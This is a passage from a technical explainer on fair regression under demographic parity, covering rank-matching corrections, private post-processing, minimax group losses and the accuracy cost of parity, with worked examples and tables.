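Squared loss again gives the weighted average, as does cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicted probabilities. Poisson regression, used for counts, usually predicts the logarithm of the expected number, but the best compromise still averages the expected numbers themselves. For example, if drivers at some rank have 0.10 expected claims a year in group A and 0.20 in group B, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the best compromise is 0.12. Averaging the logarithms would give 0.115 and underprice the risk.

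Absolute loss, |Y − q|, can place more of the adjustment on the minority. The best compromise at each rank is the median of a mixture of outcomes, 80% from A and 20% from B. The derivation assumes that people with the same f* have the same distribution of outcomes in both groups. This is not true of the running example, so suppose instead that the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 10 in both groups. At the middle rank, where f* is 50 in A and 40 in B, the median of the mixture is 48.2. If the standard deviation is only 2, the median is 49.4. As the noise vanishes, the median approaches 50, so B's predictions have to take on A's distribution while A's barely change.

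Calculating that median requires the distribution of the noise, which the designer rarely knows. The method therefore learns the common quantile function from data:

1. Fit a separate model to each group on one labelled sample, using the chosen loss.
2. Compute everyone's rank within their group on a second labelled sample.
3. Pool the groups and fit a single non-decreasing function from ranks to outcomes, again using the chosen loss.

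The last step can use isotonic regression, which finds the best non-decreasing step function, or a smooth curve made of monotone splines. Both options require outcomes in the second sample, whereas the squared-loss algorithm can use unlabelled data. But a small group no longer needs enough people to estimate its own quantile function, because all groups contribute to the common one.

The resulting predictor provably converges to the best fair one as both samples grow. If the true quantile function has two bounded derivatives and the first-stage models are accurate enough, the error shrinks roughly as n^(−5/14). Halving the error then takes about seven times as much data, compared with four times at the usual 1/√n rate. The proof of this rate requires the loss to have bounded first and second derivatives, so it doesn't cover absolute loss, whose first derivative jumps at zero.

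An earlier method for fair quantile regression used the fair predictor closest in mean square to the unconstrained one. This keeps the simple averaging formula but generally does not minimise the loss the designer cares about.

### Protecting the people in the unlabelled data

The rank-matching algorithm stores sorted lists of predictions for real people and averages entries from those lists to produce each corrected prediction. Someone who queries the model often enough might learn about those people. *Differentially Private Post-Processing for Fair Regression* (Xian, Li and colleagues, 2024) replaces the lists with noisy counts.

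Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect what an algorithm releases. Replacing that record may change the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε, so a smaller ε means stronger privacy. At ε = 0.1 the factor is 1.11, and at ε = 1 it is 2.72. The private version of the algorithm works as follows:

1. Divide the range of predictions into k bins and calculate the share of the n people in each combination of group and bin.
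2. Add random noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 2/(nε) to each share. This is equivalent to adding noise of scale 2/ε to the number of people, or 20 people at ε = 0.1.
3. Adjust the noisy shares so that each group again has a valid distribution, with cumulative shares that never decrease and end at 1.
4. Use a linear program to find the target distributions that require the smallest squared changes and differ by a KS gap of at most α.
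5. To correct a prediction, find its bin and move it to a new bin at random, with the probabilities that the linear program supplies.

Only the first two steps use individual records, so everything computed from the noisy shares is private too. The random moves are necessary because each bin holds many people. If 30% of a group is in a bin and the target distribution has only 20% there, the algorithm must move some of them to other bins.

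Privacy holds with certainty, but parity holds only with high probability. Xian and colleagues cite earlier proofs that no differentially private algorithm can always satisfy parity on its own data unless it gives everyone the same prediction. This is because a predictor that is fair on one dataset may be unfair on another that differs by one person, yet a private algorithm must be almost as likely to release it for both.

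For a group with n_s people, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the KS gap exceeds α by at most

√(k / n_s) + √k / (n_s ε)

The first term comes from sampling and the second from the privacy noise. With 2,000 people in the smallest group and 36 bins, the first term is 0.13. The second is 0.003 at ε = 1 and 0.03 at ε = 0.1, so privacy adds little to the sampling error. This matches the experiments, where ε hardly affected the results except at the strictest setting or with very many bins.

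Fewer bins always help parity in this bound, and a single bin gives everyone the same prediction. But rounding to k bins adds an error of order 1/k to the loss. Xian and colleagues find that about n^(1/3) bins, or around 20 for 10,000 people, balance the two sources of error when privacy noise does not dominate. When data are scarce or ε is small, aiming for α = 0 can backfire, because the linear program then fits the target to the noise in the counts.

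The privacy guarantee covers only the data used for the correction. The institution must also train the original model privately, and choosing k and α by trying many values on real data can also leak information.

### When the predictor may not see the group

If a predictor isn't given a person's group, it can't compute their rank within that group, so rank matching is impossible, and no general formula replaces it. Divol and Gaucher showed that the best attribute-unaware predictor also comes from a barycentre problem, but this one requires moving points in a plane onto a line. One coordinate in the plane is the expected outcome given the features, and the other measures how strongly those features suggest one group over the other. Matching ranks solves the transport problem from one line to another, but not from a plane to a line.

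Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan (2024), in *Regression under demographic parity constraints via unlabeled post-processing*, solve it numerically. Their algorithm needs two trained models. One estimates η(x), the average outcome given the features alone, and the other estimates τ_s(x), the probability that a person with features x belongs to group s. Training the second model requires people whose group is known, but the correction and later predictions don't.

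As in the method of Agarwal and colleagues, predictions must lie on a grid of levels, and each level has prices that depend on the group. The predictor is random, and its probability of choosing level y_ℓ for a person with features x is proportional to

exp(β × [Σ_s λ_{ℓ,s} (1 − τ_s(x) / p_s) − (η(x) − y_ℓ)²])

The squared term favours levels close to η(x). The λ terms are net penalties, which may be positive or negative, and they move people's predictions towards or away from a level according to how likely those people are to belong to each group. If group B makes up 20% of the population and a person's features also give them a 20% chance of belonging to B, the bracket 1 − τ_s/p_s is zero for both groups and the penalties have no effect. If that chance is 50%, the bracket is −1.5 for B and 0.375 for A, so the penalties can change the person's prediction considerably.

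The exponential form comes from an entropy term, which the algorithm adds to the loss to reward spreading probability over several levels. With M levels, this raises the squared error by at most ln(M)/β. For 101 levels and β = 10, this bound is 0.46 in the units of the running example. A larger β makes the predictor more accurate but makes the prices harder to find.

The entropy term makes the problem much easier to solve. For any values of the Lagrange multipliers, the formula gives the best predictor directly, so the algorithm does not have to retrain a model each round, as in the game of Agarwal and colleagues. The right multipliers minimise a smooth convex function called the dual. The algorithm starts with all multipliers at zero, which gives an accurate but unfair predictor, and then adjusts them using one unlabelled person's data at a time, which it can discard after use.

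Each Lagrange multiplier in the dual corresponds to one group and one prediction level, and the slope of the dual with respect to it depends on how far the group's share at that level differs from the whole population's. A small gradient guarantees a small violation of parity, while a nearly minimal value of the dual gives too weak a guarantee. Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan therefore use a version of stochastic gradient descent whose theory bounds the gradient.

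After T steps, both the excess violation and the excess loss are of order 1/√T, up to logarithms and factors that depend on the prices. The bounds also grow with

σ = √[Σ_s (1 − p_s) / p_s]

which is 2.1 in the running example and would be about 10 if group B made up 1% of the population. In practice, Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan found it useful to go through the same unlabelled people several times.

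This guarantee is weaker than the one for rank matching, partly because errors in the group model lead directly to violations of parity. If the estimated probability of belonging to B is typically off by 5 percentage points, the bound allows a combined violation of 0.26 over all groups and levels, however long the algorithm runs. Rank matching avoids this problem because it uses each person's actual group.

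The tolerance also applies to each level separately, while the KS gap adds up differences across levels. With 101 levels and a tolerance of 0.004 at each, a group's share above some cutoff could differ from the population's by about 0.2. An auditor who cares about cutoffs should therefore measure the KS gap directly.

### Does the correction treat equal people unequally?

Rank matching uses group membership directly, and critics can object that people with the same features then receive different predictions. In the running example, a member of A and a member of B who both have an f* of 50 receive predictions of 48 and 58. Where the law prohibits direct use of race or sex, an employer or insurer may be unable to apply this correction.

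How far the objection applies depends on what causes the gap between the groups. Suppose that both groups have the same mix of CVs, but the market pays members of B 10 less for the same CV. If a member of A and a member of B have identical CVs and market salaries of 50 and 40, the correction gives both 48, which removes the unequal treatment. Now suppose that the market pays everyone by the same rule, but members of A have more experience on average. If a member of each group has the same CV and a market salary of 50, the correction creates a difference of 10 between their salaries.

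Chzhen and colleagues have a salary gap of the first kind in mind, since they describe market salaries as possibly discriminatory. They defend the rule by arguing that candidates who rank equally high within their own groups should receive the same salary. This answers the objection in the second case only if the difference in experience is unfair, for example because employers used to turn members of B away. Someone who thinks the extra experience justifies higher pay has no reason to treat equal ranks in the two groups as equivalent.

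Defenders can also reply that a predictor without access to the group does not avoid the problem. It gives identical predictions to people with identical features, but the best such predictor that satisfies demographic parity effectively estimates each person's group, which Divol and Gaucher describe as indirect disparate treatment.

Leaving out the group also makes it impossible to preserve the order within groups. Divol and Gaucher proved this for every attribute-unaware predictor with parity, not just the most accurate one, provided that the original predictions η(x) violate parity and no one's features reveal their group with certainty. Suppose a fair predictor did keep everyone in each group in the order of η. Then η would be an increasing function of the fair prediction within each group. The same features occur in both groups, so this function would be the same for both. The fair predictions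 have the same distribution in each group, so η would too, contradicting the assumption that it violates parity.

Rank matching preserves the order of predictions within every group. For anyone who accepts demographic parity, that is a good reason to use group membership openly where the law allows it. Someone who rejects parity can consistently object to both kinds of correction.

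## Protecting the worst-off group while keeping demographic parity

Rank matching gives the lowest average loss that parity allows, but it spreads the cost unevenly. In the running example it raises group A's loss from 100 to 104 and group B's from 140 to 204, so the group with the less accurate predictions also bears most of the correction. A designer who wants to protect that group could instead solve

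minimise over g with parity the maximum over s of E[(Y − g)² | S = s]

Without parity, protecting the worst-off group is fairly easy with a flexible model that uses group membership as an input, because f* is the best predictor for both groups. Parity requires the groups to have the same distribution of predictions, and moving that distribution closer to what is most accurate for one group usually moves it further from what is most accurate for the other.

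With two groups, the accuracy-optimal correction of Chzhen and colleagues moves each person's prediction towards the value of f* at the same rank in the other group. The fraction of that distance it moves equals the other group's share of the population. Predictions for the minority group, B, therefore move further (80% of the way) than predictions for A (20%).

### The midpoint between two groups

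The barycentre theorem behind this correction concerns a weighted average of the groups' errors. The results below on the largest error follow from its proof, but they are not published theorems about fair regression.

Let Q be the quantile function that the groups share under parity. The proof bounds the error of each group separately, and rank matching reaches the bound in every group at once. The designer therefore only has to choose Q, and the lowest loss for group s is then

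L_s = σ_s² + ∫₀¹ (Q_s(u) − Q(u))² du

The integral is the squared W2 distance between the group's distribution and the common one. Suppose first that the designer measures loss against f*, which removes the noise variance σ_s². The task is then to find a Q that minimizes the larger of its distances from Q_A and Q_B.

By the triangle inequality, the two distances add up to at least W2, the distance between the groups. They add up to exactly W2 when Q lies on the straight line between the groups' quantile functions:

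Q = (1 − t) Q_A + t Q_B, with t between 0 and 1

For any Q off this line, some point on the line is no farther from either group. Every point on the line is a valid quantile function because it is a weighted average of the two groups' quantile functions. The squared distances are t²W2² for A and (1 − t)²W2² for B. The larger of them is smallest at t = ½, where each group has an error of W2²/4.

In the running example, this midpoint has a mean of 45. Both groups move by 5, so each has an error of 25. The accuracy-optimal correction has t = 0.2 and errors of 4 and 64. Using the midpoint instead raises the average error from 16 to 25. The midpoint doesn't depend on group sizes, so it would be the same if B made up 1% of the population.

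Chzhen and Schreuder reach the same conclusion in a different way. They let the designer choose each group's weight in the average error and describe equal weights as a "middle ground" between adapting the minority to the majority and the reverse. For two groups, equal weights also minimise the larger of the two groups' errors.

### Three or more groups

With more groups, the designer needs the point whose largest distance from any of the groups' quantile functions is as small as possible. This point, called the Chebyshev centre, is the centre of the smallest ball that contains them all. According to *Data Assimilation in Reduced Modeling* (2015), such a ball always exists and is unique in a Hilbert space, and these quantile functions belong to one. *Joint extreme-value asymptotics for the radius and centre of smallest enclosing balls* (2026) gives a short argument for uniqueness: if two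 different centres had the same smallest radius, the point halfway between them would have a smaller one. The centre is also a weighted average of the groups' quantile functions, so it is a valid quantile function.

For normal distributions, the ball becomes a circle. The squared W2 distance between two normal distributions is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations, so each group is a point in a plane whose coordinates are its mean and standard deviation. Group A is at (50, 10) and group B is at (40, 10), so the smallest circle around them has its centre at (45, 10) and a radius of 5.

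Suppose a third group C has a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 12. It lies inside the circle, so the circle stays the same even if C contains most of the population. C's error is 4. If its standard deviation were 20, the circle would have to grow, its centre would move to (45, 13.75), and all three groups would have an error of 39. A tiny group with an unusual distribution can therefore make predictions less accurate for everyone else, and its distribution is also the hardest to estimate.

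The first version of C shows why equalizing errors is a poor substitute for the minimax criterion. The only point in the plane equally far from all three groups is (45, 4.75), where every error is 53, more than twice the minimax value of 25. If the three groups had different means but the same standard deviation, no common distribution would be equally far from all of them.

Nguyen, Nguyen and Ho (2024) give the closest published definition in *Towards Marginal Fairness Sliced Wasserstein Barycenter*. One of their barycentres minimises the largest distance to any of the given distributions. They use the sliced Wasserstein distance, which averages over one-dimensional projections and reduces to the ordinary Wasserstein distance when predictions are single numbers. They knew of no earlier work on barycentres nearly equally distant from the given distributions. They apply their barycentres to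 three-dimensional shapes, image colours and autoencoders, but not to regression.

Pass (2020) proved a more general theorem earlier, in *Generalized barycenters and variance maximization on metric spaces*, relating the smallest ball around a set of points to the variance of a weighted collection of those points. When the weighted averages are unique, as they are for quantile functions, the ball's squared radius equals the largest variance that any choice of weights can produce. In fair regression, the variance for given weights is the average error under the best correction for those weights. The minimax predictor is therefore the ordinary accuracy-optimal correction for a population with a different mix of groups, the mix for which this error is largest.

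For two groups with shares p_A and p_B, the average error is p_A p_B W2². It is largest when the groups are equal in size, which again gives W2²/4. Pass cites the oldest version of this fact, Popoviciu's bound. The variance of numbers between a and b is at most (b − a)²/4, and it reaches that maximum only when half the numbers equal a and half equal b.

### When one group's outcomes are noisier

Measured against actual outcomes, the groups' losses also include noise. Noise has no effect on which predictor has the lowest average loss, but it can change which one has the lowest worst-group loss, because a group with noisier outcomes starts from a higher level. The losses on the line between the groups are

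L_A = σ_A² + t²W2² and L_B = σ_B² + (1 − t)²W2²

The first rises with t and the second falls, so the larger one is smallest where they meet:

t = ½ (1 − (σ_A² − σ_B²) / W2²)

In the running example this is ½ (1 + 40/100), or 0.7. The common mean is 43, and both groups have a loss of 149. The table compares this choice with the three sets of weights that Chzhen and Schreuder discuss. The weight on B equals t.

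| Weights | Weight on B | Common mean | Loss in A | Loss in B | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population shares | 0.2 | 48 | 104 | 204 | 124 |
| Equal | 0.5 | 45 | 125 | 165 | 133 |
| Minimax | 0.7 | 43 | 149 | 149 | 149 |
| Inverse of the shares | 0.8 | 42 | 164 | 144 | 160 |

Weighting each group by the inverse of its size to protect a minority overcorrects here and makes A the worst-off group.

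The minimax choice was also 43 when the designer had to predict a single number for everyone. The mean is the same here because keeping the order within each group lowers both losses by 100, the variance of f* within a group, and so leaves the difference between them unchanged.

The formula applies only if it gives a value between 0 and 1. If B's noise variance were 400 instead of 140, the formula would give t = 2, and the best available choice would be t = 1. Group B would keep the predictions of f*, with a loss of 400, and group A would take on B's entire distribution, with a loss of 200. A small gap between the groups can have the same effect. If the means of f* were only 5 apart, W2² would be 25, less than the original noise difference of 40, so group A would again make the whole adjustment.

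Pass's result still applies to several groups, because it allows general cost functions instead of squared distances, and each group's cost function can include its noise variance. A designer can find the group weights by running the MinimaxFair game with rank matching as the response to each set of weights, without changing the trained model.

Once the model exists, rank matching needs only unlabelled data, whereas estimating a group's noise variance requires labelled data from people outside the training set. The model's average squared error on these people overstates the noise if the model is imperfect. In the running example, overestimating the difference in noise by 20 would move t from 0.7 to 0.8 and lower everyone's prediction by 1.

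### Is a smaller worst-group loss a gain?

Replacing the accuracy-optimal correction with the minimax one lowers B's loss by 55 and raises A's by 45. Because A has four times as many members, the average loss rises from 124 to 149. Moving only to the midpoint between the two corrections achieves most of B's improvement, lowering its loss by 39 while raising the average by 9. Going the rest of the way to the minimax correction lowers B's loss by another 16 and raises the average by another 16. A limit of 165 on each group's loss would let the designer stop at the midpoint.

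One objection is that the minimax correction increases A's error because of noise that parity did not cause. At the minimax solution, A's mean squared distance from f* is 49 and B's is 9. *Minimax Regret Estimation for Generalizing Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Multisite Data* (2024), which estimates treatment effects across several study sites, notes that a few noisy sites can dominate a minimax solution. It therefore uses minimax regret, as *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Subgroups* (2024) does for groups within a population. In the parity problem, minimising the largest regret gives the midpoint again, regardless of the noise. A defender of the raw loss can reply that people are affected by the total error in their predictions, whether or not a better model could have avoided it.

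The minimax correction creates a more serious problem when the predictions set people's pay. The accuracy-optimal correction lowers A's predictions by $2,000 and raises B's by $8,000, while the minimax correction lowers A's by $7,000 and raises B's by $3,000. Everyone in both groups earns $5,000 less under the minimax correction, including the members of B it was supposed to protect. B had the larger loss under the accuracy-optimal correction because its salaries were $8,000 above the market rate, and squared loss penalizes salaries above that rate just as it does salaries below it.

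The employer's total payroll falls too. Chzhen and Schreuder proved that the correction preserves the average prediction only if that average uses the same weights as the correction. With population shares as weights, the average prediction stays at 48, which is the actual average salary, but with the minimax weights it drops to 43. An insurer who priced policies this way would collect less than it expected to pay in claims.

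So the lower worst-group loss is a real gain only where errors in both directions harm the person concerned. Using predicted grades to place university students in courses might be such a case, since a course can be too hard or too easy. With salaries, people prefer a higher number, so a designer who wants to help group B should not use squared loss to decide which group is worst off.

### Equal errors without seeing the group

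All these corrections use each person's group. In *An example of prediction which complies with Demographic Parity*, Chzhen and Schreuder (2020) construct a predictor for two groups that uses only the features and satisfies parity without giving everyone the same prediction. Its error is also equal across the two groups when measured against η(x), the average outcome given the features alone.

A linear example shows why it is hard to protect the worst-off group while keeping demographic parity. Suppose the features are independent and normal, with a variance of 1 in one group and 2 in the other. If a linear model uses the same coefficients for both groups, its predictions have twice the variance in the second group, so it can satisfy parity only if all its coefficients are zero. A model that takes group membership as an input avoids this by using different coefficients for each group.

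Their construction starts from what the groups have in common. If 5% of A and 3% of B have a certain kind of CV, then 3% of each group cancels out, because those people contribute equally to both distributions of predictions whatever the predictor does. Only the surplus of 2% in A can cause a disparity. Across all features, the surpluses of A and B have the same total size, and parity holds exactly when the predictions have the same distribution in both surpluses. The predictor then works as follows:

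1. Determine whether the person's features are more common within A or within B. If they are equally common, predict η(x).
2. Otherwise, find the rank of η(x) within the surplus of the group where the features are more common.
3. Predict the average of the two surpluses' values of η at that rank.

Any continuous, non-decreasing function of the rank would give parity in the last step. The average also gives the groups equal errors, for the same reason as the midpoint above. It is equally far from both surpluses, and the people who cancel out add the same error to each group. If the features reveal everyone's group, nobody cancels out and the method becomes the midpoint correction. The errors are equal only when measured against η, so the groups' losses against actual outcomes can still differ.

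Chzhen and Schreuder argue against using this predictor in practice. It has to infer each person's group, so a minority member who resembles the majority receives the majority's correction.

Suppose everyone works in either finance or retail. In each industry, η is normal with a standard deviation of 10 and a mean of 50 in finance and 40 in retail. Finance employs 75% of group A and 25% of group B, and within an industry the two groups have the same distribution of features. The method lowers every prediction in finance by 5 and raises every prediction in retail by 5. Both groups end up with a mean of 45 and an error of 25.

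The quarter of group B that works in finance loses 5, although B already had the lower predictions. The quarter of group A that works in retail gains 5. Since A is the larger group, its members make up 57% of retail workers, so most of the people who gain are from the majority. The order within group B also changes. A finance worker with an η of 47 now gets 42, while a retail worker with an η of 40 gets 45.

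Chzhen and Schreuder propose letting the predictor use the group, which makes guessing unnecessary. They left open whether another predictor without access to the group could satisfy parity with a lower average error. In the example, one can, by lowering the predictions for finance by 3.5 and raising those for retail by 6.5. This reduces the average error from 25 to 22.8, because finance employs 65% of the population, but the errors are then 19.8 in group A and 34.8 in group B.

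Divol and Gaucher later settled the question for two groups in general by finding the optimal predictor. This predictor gains accuracy by using how strongly the features indicate one group, not only which group they indicate.

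## What demographic parity costs in accuracy

In the running example, f* has an average loss of 108, and no predictor that satisfies demographic parity has an average loss below 124. Requiring parity therefore raises the average loss by at least 16. This increase follows from how squared error decomposes when there are two groups.

Let M* be the weighted average of the groups' quantile functions under f*, p_A Q_A + p_B Q_B, and let D* be their difference, Q_A − Q_B. A correction that keeps the order within each group replaces these with a new average M and a new difference D. Wang and colleagues expand the square and find that the correction adds this much to the loss:

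∫₀¹ (M − M*)² du + p_A p_B ∫₀¹ (D − D*)² du

Parity requires D to be zero at every rank but places no restriction on M. The cheapest fair predictor therefore leaves the average at M*, which is the barycentre, and only the second term remains:

price of parity = p_A p_B W2²

In the running example, the loss in accuracy is 0.8 × 0.2 × 100 = 16. With more groups, the loss is the weighted sum of squared W2 distances from the groups to the barycentre. It also equals the sum of p_s p_t W2² over all pairs of groups s and t.

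Chzhen and Schreuder call this sum the unfairness of f*. It therefore measures both how far f* is from parity and how much accuracy full parity would take away.

### What makes the price large or small

The increase in mean squared error grows with the square of the distance between the groups. If the group means of f* were 20 apart instead of 10, the increase would be 64, and if they were 5 apart it would be 4. Differences in spread also add to the distance. With the means still 10 apart but a standard deviation of 5 in group B instead of 10, W2² would be 125 and the increase would be 20.

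However good the features are, the loss in accuracy from demographic parity is at least p_A p_B times the squared difference between the groups' average outcomes. Since f* is the average outcome given the features and the group, its mean within a group equals that group's average outcome. The bound follows because W2² is never smaller than the squared difference in means. Parity can therefore be achieved without losing accuracy only if the groups have the same average outcome.

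The increase in overall loss from imposing parity also depends on group sizes. It would be 25 if the two groups were equally large, but only 1 if group B made up 1% of the population, even though the loss within group B would then rise by 98. A small overall increase can therefore hide a large one within a small group. Each group's share of the overall increase equals the other group's share of the population, so in the running example group B makes up 20% of the population and accounts for 80% of the increase.

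In a simulation by Wang and colleagues, three groups had shares of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, average outcomes of 1, 3 and 5, and equal spreads. The formula implies that parity should raise the mean squared error by 2.44. On new data, the error rose by 2.53, from 1.14 with the loosest tolerance to 3.67 with parity.

### Paying for part of the way

A designer who finds the full price too high can ask for less than full parity. Chzhen and Schreuder require the predictor's unfairness to be at most a fraction α of the unfairness of f*. They call this α-relative improvement, where α = 1 allows f* and α = 0 demands parity. The most accurate predictor under this constraint is a blend of f* and the best fair predictor g*:

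f_α = √α f* + (1 − √α) g*

Its price is (1 − √α)² times the full price.

In the running example, no predictor that keeps at most a quarter of the unfairness, or 4 out of 16, can add less to the loss than the blend, which adds exactly 4. The best parity correction would move such a predictor's predictions by a root-mean-square distance of at most √4 = 2. The corrected predictor satisfies parity, so it must be at least √16 = 4 away from f*. By the triangle inequality, the original predictor is therefore at least 2 away from f*, which adds at least 2² = 4 to its loss. Chzhen and Schreuder prove the general version the same way.

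For α = 1/4, the blend is an equal mix of f* and g*. The group means are 49 and 44, and the average loss is 112. For α = 1/2, the means are 49.4 and 42.3 and the average loss is 109.4, so removing half of the unfairness adds about 8.6% of the loss that full parity would add.

That figure is less favourable than it seems because unfairness is a squared distance. Halving it reduces the difference between the group means only from 10 to 7.1, and the KS gap from 0.38 to 0.28. Halving the difference itself requires α = 1/4 and adds a quarter as much to the loss as full parity does. The last steps towards parity still add the most. Reducing the difference from 10 to 9 adds 0.16 to the loss, while reducing it from 1 to 0 adds 3.04.

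Like rank matching, the blends preserve the order within each group and keep the population's average prediction at 48. Chzhen and Schreuder also proved that the blends form the Pareto frontier when unfairness is measured by W2, so no predictor can have lower loss than a blend without being more unfair, or be fairer without having higher loss. Someone who needs parity only at one particular cutoff can find solutions that lose less accuracy.

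### A fixed limit on the distance between groups

A relative target lets a very unfair model remain quite unfair. If the group means were 60 apart, α = 1/4 would still allow a difference of 30. Wang and colleagues avoid this by placing an absolute limit ε on the Wasserstein distance between groups.

With two groups and a limit ε on W2, the solution is again a blend of f* and g*, with √α = ε / W2. Its loss in accuracy relative to f* is p_A p_B (W2 − ε)². In the running example, a limit of 5 gives the same predictor as α = 1/4.

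The choice of distance matters when the difference between the groups' predictions varies across ranks. In the earlier example, the predictions differed by 2 in the bottom half and by 18 in the top half. With the group shares of the running example, full parity would raise the mean squared error by 26.2. Limiting the distance to 4 would raise it by 8.3 under W1, 12.4 under W2 and 15.7 under W∞. The increase is smallest under W1 because W1 is the weakest requirement. It limits the average difference, which is never larger than the root-mean-square difference (W2), and that is never larger than the maximum (W∞).

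With three or more groups, the blend shrinks every difference by the same factor, while the absolute limit requires no change to pairs already within it. In the three-group simulation, with the limit set at half the largest original distance, the middle group was already close enough to both of the others. The smallest group's predictions moved more than the largest group's (1.58 versus 0.54) because moving a small group adds less to the average loss.

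Wang and colleagues also ran a two-group simulation with 2,000 people in each of 50 repetitions. Setting the W2 limit at half the original distance removed almost half of the distance on new data. The increase in error was about a quarter of the increase under full parity, as the formula predicts. In a second population, where the groups differed most among people with high predictions, a W∞ limit at half the largest difference left about 62% of ranks unchanged.

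The real data cover 207,019 working adults in California in 2018. The model predicted the logarithm of income without using race. The correction used race to bring the predictions for white and non-white adults closer together. Before correction, the W2 distance between the two groups' predictions was 0.19, which corresponds to a typical difference of roughly 20% in predicted income.

| Setting | Effect on the distance | Share of variance explained (R²) |
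|---|---|---|
| No correction | none | 0.582 |
| Limit at about half the original distance | roughly halved | 0.579 |
| Full parity | down by more than 90% | 0.574 |

The accuracy loss is small because the groups' predictions were already close. Their W2 distance is 0.19, so p_A p_B W2² cannot exceed 0.009. The intermediate limit recovered 61% of the accuracy lost under parity, while the formula predicts 73%. Part of the shortfall comes from estimating people's ranks from a finite sample, which reduces accuracy somewhat even without a fairness constraint. The uncorrected model avoids that step.

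With the sample divided into white, Black and Asian adults, parity reduced R² by 0.0099 and cut the largest distance between any two groups from 0.28 to 0.08. That distance was always between the Black and Asian groups, so an auditor who compared each minority only with the white majority would have missed it.

A limit on an average distance can leave a few people far from parity. If two groups have identical predictions except in the top 1%, a W2 limit of 4 allows their predictions in that top 1% to differ by 40. The same limit on W∞ rules this out. However, none of the three distances directly controls approval rates. If predictions are tightly bunched, a difference of 1 at every rank can put all of one group above a cutoff and all of the other below it.

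### Parity at chosen quantiles or cutoffs

In the most prescriptive version of the method that Charpentier and colleagues published in March 2026, the designer chooses cutoffs z_1, …, z_M and the share of every group that must fall at or below each one:

P(f ≤ z_m | S = s) = ℓ_m for every group s and every m

If the predictions have a continuous distribution, this also fixes the quantiles. For example, requiring half of each group's predictions to be at or below 48 is the same as requiring both groups to have a median prediction of 48.

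The best predictor on a grid of levels gives each person the level y that minimises

p_s (y − f*(x, s))² + Σ_m λ_{s,m} 1{y ≤ z_m}

where 1{y ≤ z_m} is 1 if y is at or below the cutoff and 0 otherwise. Like the constraint player's prices, the multiplier λ_{s,m} moves only people near its cutoff.

The predictor gives both groups in the running example a median of 48 by lowering predictions between 48 and 50 to 48 in group A and raising predictions between 40 and 48 to just above 48 in group B. The loss rises only to 109.4. But the correction doesn't change the predictions for high earners, so 16% of group A and 2% of group B still have predictions above 60.

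Charpentier and colleagues tested the method on 4,000 simulated people in two equal groups, repeating the simulation 30 times. One version set targets at the three quartiles of the whole population, and each of the other two made one group match the other group's quartiles. All three reduced the disparity at the quartiles, but accuracy fell more when the targets were far from a group's own distribution. Adding cutoffs brought the whole distributions closer together but increased the error. A test on crime rates in 1,994 American communities showed the same pattern.

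The simulated population makes full parity look especially bad because its groups differ by about 32 in average outcome before Charpentier and colleagues cap the outcomes at 100. Without the cap, the floor derived above means that parity would add at least 250 to the mean squared error, far more than the noise contributes. In a population like the Californian one, localised constraints can avoid much less added error.

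The designer can also abuse the choice of points. Charpentier and colleagues warn that a poor choice can hide disparities elsewhere in the distribution or serve as superficial compliance. They recommend publishing the chosen targets, testing alternatives and reporting other measures of disparity.

### Parity only in the tail

*Demographic Parity Tails for Regression*, from April 2026, requires the groups' cumulative distributions to agree at every value from a threshold c upwards, with a fixed share p of each group at or below c. The solution replaces each group's quantile function with

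- the smaller of c and Q_s(u), for ranks u up to p
- the larger of c and Σ_a p_a Q_a(u), for ranks above p

If the weighted average at rank p is below c, no exact optimum exists. The predictor must then place people just above the threshold, and it can come as close to the lowest possible loss as the designer likes.

In the running example, suppose the threshold is 58 and 16% of each group exceeds it. Predictions between 58 and 60 for members of A drop to 58, and everyone in the top 16% of either group receives the same prediction as under full parity. The loss is 110.6. Any cutoff above 58 now selects equal shares of both groups. The shares selected at a cutoff of 45 are unchanged, and the KS gap is still 0.38.

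The correction also creates a jump in the predictions. A member of B with an f* of 49.9 keeps that prediction, while one with an f* of 50.1 receives 58.1. Under full parity, their predictions would be 57.9 and 58.1. If the predictions set salaries, this small difference in measured merit would change pay by about $8,000.

The designer can also let the algorithm choose p to minimise the loss. In the example, this reduces the loss in accuracy from 2.6 to 2.2, but by admitting fewer people. Under f*, 21% of A and 4% of B exceed 58, compared with 11% of each group under the optimal p. Fewer people are admitted because lowering the predictions for many members of A slightly adds less squared error than raising those for members of B by a large amount. An institution with a fixed number of places should therefore set p itself.

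The tail method's experiments used random forests to predict law students' grades, crime rates and Californian house prices, with 20 random splits of each dataset. Lowering the threshold applied parity to more of the distribution and gradually moved both the error and the KS gap from the uncorrected model's values to those under full parity.

The table compares the options in the running example. Halving the unfairness and equalising the medians cost the same, but they help different people.

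| Requirement | Average loss | KS gap | Share of A above 60 | Share of B above 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (f*) | 108.0 | 0.38 | 16% | 2% |
| Half the unfairness | 109.4 | 0.28 | 14% | 4% |
| A quarter of the unfairness | 112.0 | 0.20 | 14% | 5% |
| Both medians at 48 | 109.4 | 0.34 | 16% | 2% |
| Parity above 58, with 16% of each group there | 110.6 | 0.38 | 12% | 12% |
| Full parity | 124.0 | 0 | 12% | 12% |

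### Is it really a cost?

All these losses compare predictions with recorded outcomes. Critics of demographic parity consider this the right comparison. They argue that if one group really does have more accidents or better grades, parity forces the model to ignore that fact, and the resulting errors harm someone. Defenders reply that the records may be the product of discrimination, in which case a predictor that departs from them may be closer to the truth.

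The price formula shows how much bias the defenders' argument needs. Suppose that group B's recorded salaries are too low by the same amount d for everyone, and that group A's are correct. Measured against the corrected salaries, moving from f* to full parity changes the average loss by

p_A p_B × 10 × (10 − 2d) = 16 − 3.2d

where 10 is the recorded difference between the groups. Parity reduces accuracy if d is below 5 and improves it if d is above 5. The break-even point is half the recorded difference, whatever the group sizes.

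The next table gives the average squared distance from the corrected version of f*, leaving out the noise.

| Understatement of B's salaries | f* | Difference halved (α = 1/4) | Full parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 10 | 20 | 8 | 4 |

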